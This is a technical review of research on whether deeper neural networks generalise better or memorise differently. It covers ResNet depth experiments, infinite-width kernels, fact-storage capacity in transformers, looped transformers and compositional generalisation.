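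At every width, test loss first fell with depth and then rose. The paper plots these curves but doesn't state the best depth for each width. An earlier version, *Do Deeper Convolutional Networks Perform Better?* (Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler, 2020), tested networks of up to 50 layers. At widths 32 and 64, test loss had begun to rise by 50 layers, so the best depth was below 50. At width 16, test loss had levelled off but not yet risen.

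They also tried networks of width 8, which did not reach zero training loss even at large depths. Their test loss fell and then levelled off without clearly rising, as one would expect if extra layers help mainly when a network does not yet fit its data. The appendix suggests that some of the other narrow networks also needed a certain depth to reach zero training loss, so a better fit may explain part of the initial fall in their test loss, though it can't explain the later rise.

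How the layers were added probably affects where the rise begins. From 30 layers upwards, all new blocks went into the third stage, which has 39 of the 49 blocks in the 100-layer network. In a separate comparison at width 32, adding blocks to the third stage gave worse results than adding them to the first.

Deeper networks also had more parameters. At width 64, going from 34 to 100 layers raises the number from about 21 million to about 60 million. But the number of parameters can't fully explain why deeper networks did worse on test data, because widening a ResNet also adds parameters, and Nichani and colleagues found that test error fell as their networks got wider. Adding layers may not be the only harmful way to enlarge a network, though. In ResNets with 10 and 18 layers, test loss also rose when they enlarged the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer moves across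 the image.

A rise in test loss doesn't always mean more mistakes, so it helps to look at accuracy as well. Nichani and colleagues measured it in simpler convolutional networks, without residual connections, on CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet images. Beyond a certain depth, test accuracy fell even though training accuracy had reached 100%. It approached the accuracy of a wide fully connected network and sometimes dropped below it. The decline seemed to start at a greater depth when there were more classes to distinguish.

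Other researchers had reported steady gains from depth, notably with EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers. Nichani and colleagues reply that these results do not contradict the U-shaped curve, because the networks did not reach nearly zero training loss. They add that in the original ResNet paper, a network with over a thousand layers did worse than shallower ones. Still, no single depth limit applies to every design. For example, a later 1,001-layer network by Kaiming He and colleagues had a lower test error than their original 110-layer one, though the two differ in more than depth.

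### The same curve at infinite width

The deepest ResNets may have done worse because training found poor solutions, even though it reached zero loss. Nichani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with kernel regression, which solves for its weights exactly instead of searching for them. With suitable scaling, gradient descent gives the same predictions as kernel regression as a network's layers become infinitely wide. The prediction for a new image is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The formula for similarity, called the kernel, depends on the network's depth.

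One experiment used 250 photographs of planes and 250 of trucks from CIFAR-10. The kernel method fit all 500 perfectly at every depth. Test loss fell up to a critical depth, beyond which it rose and accuracy got worse. The same pattern appeared with two, five and ten classes and 100 training images per class. Since the pattern appears in the kernel method, it does not require batch normalisation, random starting weights or a limited width. However, the training sets were tiny because the calculation is slow. It took about two days for 500 training and 500 test images at depth 500.

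### How depth changes the way pixels combine

To explain the curve, Nichani and colleagues removed the nonlinear units from the infinitely wide network. The similarity between two images x and x′ is then

K(x, x′) = Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ xᵢ x′ⱼ

where xᵢ is pixel i of the first image, x′ⱼ is pixel j of the second, and the weight θᵢⱼ says how much that pair of pixels counts. Depth affects the similarity only through these weights.

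Take images that are a single row of four pixels, and a network that averages over all positions before its output. Without any convolutional layers, all the weights are 1, so the similarity is just the total brightness of one image times that of the other. Adding a layer with filters three pixels wide replaces each weight by

θᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁ + θᵢⱼ + θᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁

where weights beyond the edge of the image count as zero. Pairs of pixels that are far apart reach the edge sooner, so their weights grow more slowly. The table gives the largest weight at each distance, relative to the weight for a middle pixel paired with itself.

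| Convolutional layers | Same pixel | Neighbours | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With no layers, the kernel ignores where the light and dark areas are. With very many layers, it compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other image and loses the correlations between neighbouring pixels, so an image with a thin line moved by one pixel would register as a completely different image. At a moderate depth, the kernel combines nearby pixels, which suits most images.

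Nichani and colleagues also proved that if the right answer is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights β, the error that would remain even with noise-free labels shrinks as the matrix of θ's moves towards ββᵀ. They tested this on 100 handwritten zeros and ones, fitting the kernel to ten at a time. As depth increased, the loss on all 100 fell and then rose, and it was lowest at about the depth where the matrix was most closely aligned with β.

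This account shows how a best depth can arise, but it probably doesn't fully explain the curves for nonlinear networks. If the filters wrap around the edges of the image, no pair of pixels reaches an edge, and the linear kernel stays the same at every depth. Yet the nonlinear kernel still had a U-shaped curve with wrapped filters. It also takes a great many layers to approach the limit in which neighbouring pixels no longer matter. By the paper's formulas, once a linear network for images 28 pixels across is very deep, halving the relative weight of neighbouring pixels takes roughly 2,400 more layers.

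The 2020 version gave a different explanation, based on an example with two small training images, one with a blue pixel in the top left corner and the other with a red pixel there. In the test images, the coloured pixel is somewhere in the bottom right. A linear convolutional network with five layers classified all the test images correctly. Networks with 20 or more layers still fitted both training images but did no better than guessing on the test images. Their solution was close to the one a single fully connected layer finds, which relies on the top left pixel because the training images differ only there.

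In this example, the deeper networks learned a concept less suited to generalisation, the opposite of what Szymanski and colleagues proposed. Nichani and colleagues concluded that practitioners should reduce depth once training accuracy reaches 100%. The 2021 version leaves this advice out.

### What happens at infinite depth?

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, analysed fully connected yes-or-no classifiers as first their width and then their depth goes to infinity. How these networks classify in this limit depends on the activation function, the nonlinear rule each unit applies.

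| Activation function | Prediction for a new input |
|---|---|
| ReLU | The most common label in the training set, whatever the input |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | The label of the nearest training example |
| Certain other functions, including some cubic polynomials | A vote in which closer training examples count more |

In the last case, an example's vote is roughly proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is its distance from the new input. Suppose one example labelled "yes" is at distance 1 and ten labelled "no" are at distance 2. The "yes" vote is 1 for any α. If α is 1, the "no" votes total 10 × ½ = 5, so the answer is "no". If α is 5, they total 10/32, or about 0.3, so the answer is "yes". As α increases, the classifier behaves less like a majority vote and more like a nearest-neighbour rule.

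The exponent is

α = −2 log(A′²) / log(B′)

where A′ is the average slope of the activation function for normally distributed inputs and B′ is the average squared slope. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that the classifier is optimal when α equals the number of dimensions of the data, meaning that with enough examples no other classifier makes fewer mistakes. For two-dimensional data, the function (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 meets this condition. It has A′² = ½ and B′ = 2, so α = 2.

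All these classifiers fit their training data, including any wrong labels. The ReLU version learns nothing useful about new inputs, while the optimal one classifies them well using the memorised examples. Extremely deep networks that memorise their data can therefore generalise well or fail to, depending on their activation function.

The theorem may help explain why very deep ReLU kernels do badly, but it does not determine what should happen with the planes and trucks, because the vote between 250 of each would be tied and the theorem covers only fully connected networks. It also assumes infinite width, so it has little bearing on networks whose representations change substantially during training.

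### Copying an image or memorising it

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied a task that makes it easy to see what a network has learned. They trained networks to reproduce a single image, a handwritten 7. A network can fit this example perfectly with either of two simple rules, copying whatever image it receives or ignoring the input and always drawing the 7.

Convolutional networks with up to about five layers learned to copy nearly any image, apart from flaws at the edges. Somewhat deeper ones acted like edge detectors. A 20-layer network output the 7 whatever the input, and making its layers far wider did not change this.

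The deep network had no easy way to draw the 7, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere. Without help from the input, such a layer can tell positions apart only by their distance from the image's edges. The 20-layer network built up the 7 from the edges inwards over many layers, so its depth allowed it to memorise in an elaborate way.

Depth affects what fully connected networks learn even when it doesn't increase the range of functions they can represent. After training on an image of a 7, a single linear layer turned unrelated images into random noise, while deep linear networks tended to produce the 7. Deep linear networks can't represent any functions that a single linear layer can't, so the added layers changed which solution gradient descent found.

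Zhang and colleagues attribute the convolutional result partly to the random starting weights. In an untrained 20-layer network, repeated smoothing removed so much detail that a simple classifier could make little use of the representations beyond the sixth layer. The later layers therefore had little information about the input from which to learn to copy it.

More data can overcome this bias. A 20-layer convolutional network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits learned to copy its input, and it copied other kinds of image reasonably well too. A ten-layer fully connected network trained on the same digits copied new digits but failed on images that were not digits. So the 20-layer network's failure with one example doesn't mean that depth always favours memorisation. When there is little data, different rules can fit the training examples, and the network's inductive bias determines which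 one it learns. In this case, greater depth made that bias worse.

### Is it better to add width?

Park and colleagues proved that depth can reduce the number of parameters needed for memorisation. They also trained residual networks with 5 to 30 channels and 5 to 50 blocks on CIFAR-10. Networks with 15 channels reached over 99% training accuracy, but those with 5 channels could not fit the data. Once the networks fitted the data, adding channels raised test accuracy more than adding blocks did.

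This comparison somewhat favours width, because doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights in each block, while doubling the number of blocks doubles the total. A second experiment avoids that problem by comparing five networks with about 50,000 parameters each. The deeper, narrower networks had higher training accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their test accuracy was higher on SVHN but lower on CIFAR-10.

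The CIFAR-10 result casts doubt on Szymanski and colleagues' claim, which rests on a similar fall in training error at a fixed number of parameters. In Park and colleagues' networks, the lower error came with worse predictions on new images, so it is poor evidence of better concepts. The SVHN result doesn't remove this doubt, because the deeper networks may have done better on new images simply by fitting the data more closely. However, Park and colleagues used small residual networks, and the results could differ in the larger, fully connected networks that Szymanski and colleagues used.

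Recent work supports the benefit of width. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), test accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4% in a network just large enough to fit the 10,000 training images to 96.9% in a far larger one. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) offers an explanation. Beyond a certain width, new units mostly copy features the network has already learned instead of fitting irrelevant details. The copies are imperfect, so combining them works like averaging the predictions of many networks. As width grows, the error approaches that of a large ensemble, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√width.

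Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the effects of training from those of the architecture by comparing networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with networks whose weights were random, all with zero training error. When training examples were scarce, greater width improved generalisation because of a bias in gradient descent, not in the architecture. Greater depth made generalisation worse, and random and trained networks behaved similarly, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. On this view, more of the functions that fit the data generalise poorly in a deeper network, as a share of the total, and a better training algorithm would have to avoid them.

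That share need not be large, however. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn at random from all those, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can also explain the data, they proved that the error on new examples is at most of order

w × d × W × D / n

up to logarithmic factors. The reason is that the small network's function corresponds to a vast number of weight settings in the large one, far more than the functions that fit the data but generalise badly.

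For W = 100, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 30,000. In a bound based on the VC dimension of the whole large network, it would be about W²D², or a million. The new bound weakens equally fast as depth or width increases, so it doesn't explain why the two had different effects in Peleg and Hein's experiments. It is also only an upper limit, so the actual error could stay flat or fall as layers are added.

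### Newer experiments on depth

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, found a similar curve when they trained ResNets of various depths and widths five times each. On CIFAR-10, test loss first fell with depth and then rose noticeably. On CIFAR-100, it did not rise again within the range they tested, possibly because the networks were not deep enough. This is only a partial replication because they used the same training settings for every network, so some may not have fitted the data perfectly.

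In their theory, a new residual block that starts by copying its input can help if a small change to its weights would reduce the expected loss on new data. But the block also gives the network more ways to fit chance patterns in the training set. More data reduces this risk. As the network gets deeper, the benefit of adding another block tends to shrink, and at some point it may no longer outweigh the risk of overfitting.

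The best depth also depended on width, but in a different way from the earlier ResNet experiments. In Cheng and colleagues' results, extra layers were most likely to harm narrow networks, whereas the narrowest networks that Nichani and colleagues trained showed no clear rise in test loss. The two studies used different ResNet designs and ranges of width, and their networks may also have differed in how closely they fitted the training data. Measuring test error only among networks with zero training error, over the same depths and widths, would show whether the disagreement is real.

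Deeper networks can generalise better on tasks other than image classification. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) trained fully connected networks on artificial functions, including some that depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. With the same number of training examples, deeper networks had lower error on new inputs, while extra width had no effect beyond a certain point. The structure of these functions may suit layered computation better than that of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, in which case the best depth depends on the task as much as on the network.

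## Do deeper language models memorise less and reason better?

Deeper language models do not seem to memorise less. The number of unrelated facts a transformer can store depends mainly on its number of parameters, and adding layers normally adds parameters. Depth helps more clearly with problems that require several sequential steps. A model can gain much of that benefit by running the same layers repeatedly, which adds steps but no storage capacity. Depth here means the number of transformer layers, excluding the embedding and output layers.

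### Storing random facts

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's capacity as the largest number of random facts it could learn with 100% accuracy. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris is the capital of France", but the object was chosen at random, so the model could only memorise it. The model received the subject and the relation as two tokens and had to predict the object.

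One layer was enough for the largest dataset, which had 49,920 facts (three relations for each of 16,640 subjects). The layer's width was only 19, whereas language models usually have widths in the hundreds or thousands.

However, most of the storage was outside the layer. Each of the 16,640 entities had its own vector of 19 numbers in the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and training adjusted these vectors too. The table held about 316,000 of the model's 321,000 parameters. Since each fact picks out one of 16,640 entities, it contains log₂ 16,640 ≈ 14 bits of information. The model therefore stored

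49,920 × 14 / 321,000 ≈ 2.2 bits per parameter

Basareh and colleagues emphasise that capacity grew exponentially with width. But the embedding table grew along with the number of facts, and capacity levelled off at 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter when all parameters were counted. When they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 144 entities with 64 relations, the table shrank and the smallest sufficient layer width rose from 6 to 46.

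To study depth, they fixed the width at 8 and looked for the largest set of facts each model could learn. The last two columns of the table below come from their formulas for model size.

| Layers | Facts memorised | Facts per layer | Parameters, including embeddings | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 730 | 2,900 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 790 | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 640 | 10,400 | 2.4 |
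| 8 | 3,290 | 411 | 15,800 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 303 | 26,900 | 1.9 |

Capacity kept growing up to 16 layers, but more slowly than depth. A statistical test ruled out a linear relationship but could not distinguish a logarithmic curve from a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. The amount stored per parameter changed little.

The smallest one-layer models that could learn 3,120 facts had an average width of 12.7, or about 15,300 parameters. The eight-layer model stored 3,290 facts with about 15,800 parameters. At this nearly equal budget, dividing the parameters among more layers made almost no difference to how many facts the model could store.

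The capacities reached in training may understate what deeper models can do. Each run had at most 40,000 passes over the facts after a warm-up. Successful one-layer models typically needed about half of that, while deeper ones needed 77% to 91%, so a longer limit might have raised the deeper models' capacity. Deeper models also trained less stably. A run counted as a failure if it reached 100% accuracy but did not hold it for 50 steps, and the share of such runs rose from 2.9% with one layer to 10.3% with eight. Training settings also affected the results. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, one-layer models had to be far wider to learn the same facts.

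### Looping adds no storage

Comparing looped and standard models with the same number of parameters shows whether depth alone increases how much a model can store. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Each biography gave five random attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The models had 1 to 40 million parameters and ran their layers either once (standard) or four times (looped). Each biography appeared 1,000 times in every model's training.

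They estimated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct attribute values. If an attribute has 200 possible values, learning it takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A model that gives the correct value a probability of ½ is still missing one bit, so it has stored about 6.6 bits.

Models with and without loops both stored about two bits per parameter. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to eight loops in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* and got the same result. So adding a layer increases storage because it adds parameters, but rerunning an existing layer does not increase storage.

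Transformers do not always store two bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who first reported that figure, measured only one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. John Morris and colleagues estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random sequences.

In theory, a deep network can memorise many more labels per parameter, but only with extremely precise weights. These experiments show no sign that ordinary training produces such weights.

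### Memorising wrong answers

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add two four-digit numbers, with 2% to 10% of the answers replaced by wrong ones. A model with four layers of width 256 memorised all the wrong answers, while one with eight layers of width 128 did not memorise all of them. Because the models differed in both depth and width, this result does not show that depth alone reduces memorisation.

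But the four-layer model was twice as wide, so its layers had twice as many parameters in total. An eight-layer model would have needed a width of about 181 to match that total.

A lack of storage probably does not explain the failure either. The eight-layer model had about 1.6 million parameters in its layers, which could store roughly three million bits at two bits per parameter. The wrong answers contained at most about 52,000 bits (up to 4,000 answers of up to 13 bits each). The narrower model may have needed more training, or its narrow layers may have made the wrong answers harder to learn. Neither explanation would mean that depth reduces memorisation.

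The same study included questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". The model had to combine two facts from the training data: who Adam's mentor was and who that person had a crush on. With 10% of the training answers wrong, a model with four layers of width 256 answered only 68% of new questions correctly, so Du and colleagues used eight layers for this task. Doubling the number of layers also doubled their total parameter count, so the improvement may not come from depth alone.

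Du and colleagues also studied how a model produces a memorised answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the representations in earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered at that point. In the addition model, the second-to-last layer gave the first digit of the correct sum about half of the time, even for sums whose wrong answers the model had memorised. It gave the memorised digit about 10% of the time, whereas the last layer gave it almost every time.

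The two-step questions gave a similar result. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor from the representation, the model became less likely to give the wrong answers it had memorised, even though a model could store a wrong answer to the question about Adam without identifying his mentor.

So the models stored exceptions by building on the computation they used to answer other questions correctly. This fits the idea that memorisation can use concepts that generalise, but it does not show that deeper models do this more.

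### Adding steps without adding parameters

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2024), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues trained three kinds of model to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the number of parameters. One had a few layers, one ran the same few layers several times, and one had as many distinct layers as the looped model had steps. The table shows the results for models that stored a single layer.

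| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8 numbers | 0.1% | 99.9% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 jumps through a string of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Chained arithmetic | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

In the addition task, the model had to add several three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. In the letter task, it had to find an earlier occurrence of the current letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat. The arithmetic problems defined variables in terms of one another, and the answer was the remainder after dividing by 7. Guessing would score at least 25% on the letter task and 14% on the arithmetic problems.

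The looped and unlooped one-layer models had the same number of parameters, so extra storage cannot explain the gain from 0.1% to 99.9%. The gain could come from running more steps in sequence or from doing twelve times as much computation, since looping adds both.

The steps plausibly matter because some computations happen in rounds, each of which depends on the one before. To add eight numbers, for example, one can add them in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, and then add the last two results. The operation is the same in every round, so the same weights can perform it each time. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve a general version of this problem if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

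These results do not show that depth helps a model learn a better rule among several that fit its training data. The models could not have memorised the answers, because there are 10²⁴ ways to choose eight three-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros. But the one-layer model had not learned to add eight numbers at all, whereas Szymanski and colleagues' claim is about what networks learn when they do fit their training data.

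### More loops in larger language models

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The standard model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. They compared it with a four-layer model of the same width and with a model that ran four layers six times.

| Measure | 4 layers | 4 layers, 6 loops | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
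| Closed-book questions | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Open-book questions | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Reasoning primitives | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. Closed-book questions require the model to recall facts from training, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer. The reasoning primitives are tiny puzzles that the model can solve from the prompt alone, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?".

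Looping improved every score without adding parameters. Replacing the six loops with 24 distinct layers kept the number of steps the same but added parameters. This raised the closed-book score by another two-thirds, a much larger relative gain than on open-book questions or maths. The looped model did better than the model with 24 distinct layers on the reasoning primitives.

The closed-book score depends on more than storage, though, because looping raised it from 1.8 to 6.7. A model must also learn facts from ordinary prose during training and understand the questions. The looped model was better at predicting text in general, which probably helped with both. To allow for this, Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and standard models at stages of training when they predicted text equally well. The two kinds of model followed nearly the same trend in closed-book scores, but the looped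 models did better on open-book questions and maths.

The 24-layer model was expressive enough to match the looped model exactly, since its six groups of four layers could all have had the same weights. Its worse performance on the reasoning primitives must therefore come from training. Apparently, a model learns a reusable step more easily when its design forces it to reuse that step.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive groups of four layers towards similar weights. With a strong penalty, its perplexity was 7.38, about the same as without the penalty, and its closed-book score rose slightly from 11.2 to 12.5. Its score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on maths problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on reasoning primitives. A model can therefore gain the benefits of repetition without losing storage capacity.

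Small differences in these scores mean little, however. For instance, a standard eight-layer model scored 17.1 on the maths problems, slightly lower than a standard six-layer model.

When Saunshi and colleagues ran four layers up to 12 times, each doubling of effective depth added about the same number of accuracy points, so each further loop helped less. On reasoning primitives, doubling the depth by looping added 1.19 times as many points as doubling it with new layers.

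A model can perform worse when it loops through its layers more times than it did in training. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to loop through its 24 layers up to four times. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 41% after one loop, 67% after four and 64% after eight.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between knowledge and mathematics with a different kind of loop. Each of the model's 12 layers could repeat itself up to three times before passing its result on. The model predicted mathematical text better than a standard 36-layer model (1.69 bits per byte compared with 1.80, where lower is better), but it answered fewer commonsense questions correctly (50.1% compared with 52.3%).

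They then gave the looped model extra storage, a set of vectors that its layers could look up and that stayed fixed after training. They tested three versions, which differed only in how readily the model used these vectors at the start of training. Commonsense accuracy rose to 51.1% in one version and fell to 48.1% and 47.2% in the other two. The models were small, with around 200 million parameters, and the mathematical score measures how well a model predicts text, not how many problems it solves.

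### Depth at a fixed parameter budget

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) varied depth without looping, in three series of models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each series, deeper models had the same number of parameters as shallower ones because the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately, was smaller. The attention mechanism and the width of the hidden vector stayed the same.

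The researchers trained the models on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on tasks that require combining familiar elements in new ways. In one task, COGS, the model translates sentences into logical formulas. The model might see "hedgehog" only as a subject during training, then have to handle it as an object in the test. Other test sentences have new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in the training set.

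Deeper models generally did better, but most of the gain came from the first few layers. Accuracy levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on two other tasks, regardless of model size. The pattern was less regular on the fourth task, which was turning active sentences into passive ones. Extra layers mainly helped models handle familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on new sentence structures.

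Predictions of ordinary text also improved less with each added layer. The best depth was 5 layers in the smallest series, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest. Beyond these depths, the feed-forward parts became too narrow and perplexity rose slightly. Liu and colleagues later found the same diminishing returns in larger models.

Petty and colleagues tested whether depth improved generalisation only by making models better at predicting text or at the fine-tuning task. They fine-tuned deeper models taken from earlier in training, when their perplexity was no better than that of a fully trained shallower model. On COGS, the deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers. They also compared models with equal loss on familiar kinds of sentence, and the deeper ones again did better on new kinds.

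This is better evidence for Szymanski and colleagues' claim than their own depth experiment, because the models had the same parameter budget and did equally well on familiar sentences. It suggests that depth helped the models learn rules that carried over to new combinations. But each of these checks used only one run per model, and Petty and colleagues did not measure how much the models memorised.

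### Different results at the same depth

In several experiments, looped models and standard models with the same number of steps did not perform equally well, which suggests that depth alone does not explain the gains in reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues compared standard models with looped models, which run the same layers several times, on nested arithmetic. The models had to calculate an expression such as (a × b) + c and give the remainder after dividing by 23, without writing any intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a standard 12-layer model got 35% right. A model that ran three layers four times got 92% right, and one that ran two layers six times got 78%. But a model that ran six layers twice did no better than the standard model, so the advantage depended on how many layers the model had and how many times it ran them.

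Another experiment tested questions that combine three stored facts. Each model trained on a limited number of different questions and then answered new ones. Models with more loops learned to do this from fewer questions than a model that ran the same six layers once. One possible explanation is that a looped model has to learn an operation only once, while a standard model has to learn it separately in several layers, each of which may need its own examples.

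*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) found an even larger difference on a task with a known answer at every step. The prompt listed the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and gave a starting node. The model had to follow the links for up to 15 steps and name the node it reached. A model counted as solving the task if it was right at least 80% of the time for every number of steps.

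With a learning rate of 0.001, a model that ran four layers eight times solved the task in all five training runs. A standard model with 32 layers never did, although it had eight times as many parameters. But the result depended heavily on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Four layers, eight loops | 32 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
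| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The standard model could therefore represent a solution, and it often found one at lower learning rates. At the highest learning rate, it also solved the task in two of five runs when Sesodia and colleagues trained some of its intermediate layers to predict the answer. Looping seems to have made a solution easier to find.

Part of the looped model's advantage may come from how its weights were initialised rather than from sharing them. Sesodia and colleagues set some of its weights to zero so that each layer initially passed its input on unchanged, but they did not do this for the standard model. Very deep networks are often easier to train from such a start. Initialising both models the same way would show how much of the difference comes from looping.

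Some depth was still necessary. At a learning rate of 0.001, no model with an effective depth of eight or less solved the task. In a harder version with 32 nodes, trained with the learning rate of 0.0003 that had suited both models, the looped model learned to follow six links in one of three runs and at most one in the other two. The standard model never learned to follow more than one.

The two kinds of model also solved the 16-node task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' representations to read each node on the path. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another over successive loops. The model usually advanced by about one link per loop when it had at least as many loops as links to follow; with fewer loops, it followed several links within a loop. In the standard model that solved the task, almost nothing beyond the starting node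 was readable until layer 25, after which the remaining nodes became readable in quick succession.

### When do stored facts become readable?

In that task, the prompt contained all the links. Massoli and colleagues studied models that had to retrieve facts from their weights instead. They trained models that looped 11 layers four or eight times to memorise the biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. After each loop, they fitted a linear map to the representation and measured how many bits of each attribute the model's output layer could then recover.

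By the last loop, the models had nearly the same score, about 8.9 bits per attribute, regardless of the number of people. But when there were more facts, they became readable in later loops. In the eight-loop models, the score reached 95% of its final value after 3.9 loops with 20,000 people, 5.5 with 50,000 and 6.7 with 100,000.

The models spread retrieval over the available loops, rather than needing more steps to find a fact among more facts. The four-loop models reached the same point after 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 loops, or about the same share of the loops they had.

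The delay disappeared when Massoli and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer after every loop and let it scale its representation differently each time. Almost everything was then readable after the first loop, when the score was within 0.02 bits of its final value in all eight configurations they tested, although they trained only one model of each kind. So retrieving a single fact needed only one pass through the 11 layers, even with 100,000 people.

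Standard models retrieved facts later than the four-loop models did. In standard models with 44 or 88 distinct layers and the same width, the score reached half its final value only after 81% to 88% of the layers, compared with 25% to 65% of the depth in the four-loop models. The final scores were similar, so the standard models had stored about as many facts, but these became readable only near the last layers.

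This timing may matter when a model must combine facts, because it has to find each fact before looking up the next. Massoli and colleagues studied this in a model that ran four layers six times and answered questions by chaining ten stored facts. The people or things along the chain became readable in order, as the nodes had in Sesodia and colleagues' task.

A test of whether the model used these intermediate results replaced the part of its representation that identified the current link in the chain. The replacement came from a question that had reached a different link but had the same relations left to follow. The final answer then changed to match the other chain in 79% to 99% of cases. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, except after the first loop, when they produced the same answer about half the time.

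When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same link by a different route, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. From that point on, its answer depended on which link it had reached and hardly at all on the route.

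## Do deeper networks memorise shared patterns instead of single examples?

Extra layers can help a network store patterns that many examples share, at least when nested rules generate the data. But deep networks still store single examples when no pattern connects them. Networks with one hidden layer can also store both a rule and its exceptions.

The idea that depth improves what a network memorises can mean three things. Deeper networks might memorise less. They might memorise as much, but store patterns common to many examples, while a shallower network stores each example separately. Or they might be able to store a larger number of arbitrary answers and also learn rules better.

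One could test which version is right by training networks of different depths, but with the same number of parameters, on data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random, since each version predicts different results.

| Effect of depth | Random labels the network can store | Rule-following examples it gets right only after training on them | Errors on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
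| Less memorisation | Fewer | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| Storage of shared patterns | About as many | Fewer | Fewer |
| More of both | More | No clear prediction | Fewer |

The third column uses Feldman's definition, which also allows degrees of memorisation. If networks trained on a photograph always label it correctly and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, the photograph's score is 0.8. If networks trained without it are right 95% of the time, the score is 0.05, and the correct label comes mostly from patterns in other photographs.

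The second column requires increasing the number of random labels until the networks fail to store them all, because two networks that both store 1,000 labels may differ in how many more they could have stored.

### Do wide networks memorise and deep ones generalise?

A popular version of the idea, that wide networks memorise and deep networks generalise, probably comes from *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016), which describes a system that recommends apps in Google's app store. The "wide" part of that system is a linear model without hidden layers, not a network with wide layers. "Wide" refers to its large set of input features.

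Many of these features are combinations. For example, one feature is 1 if a user has installed Netflix and the store is showing them Pandora, and 0 otherwise. The model learns a weight for this feature from how often such users install Pandora. If the combination never occurs in the training data, the model learns nothing about it.

The "deep" part turns each categorical feature, such as an installed app, into a vector of 32 numbers and passes the vectors through three hidden layers. Apps that appeal to similar users can get similar vectors, so what the network learns about one app carries over to others. Cheng, Koc and colleagues attribute this to the vectors, not to the number of layers. They note that factorisation machines, which multiply such vectors together, can also handle new combinations.

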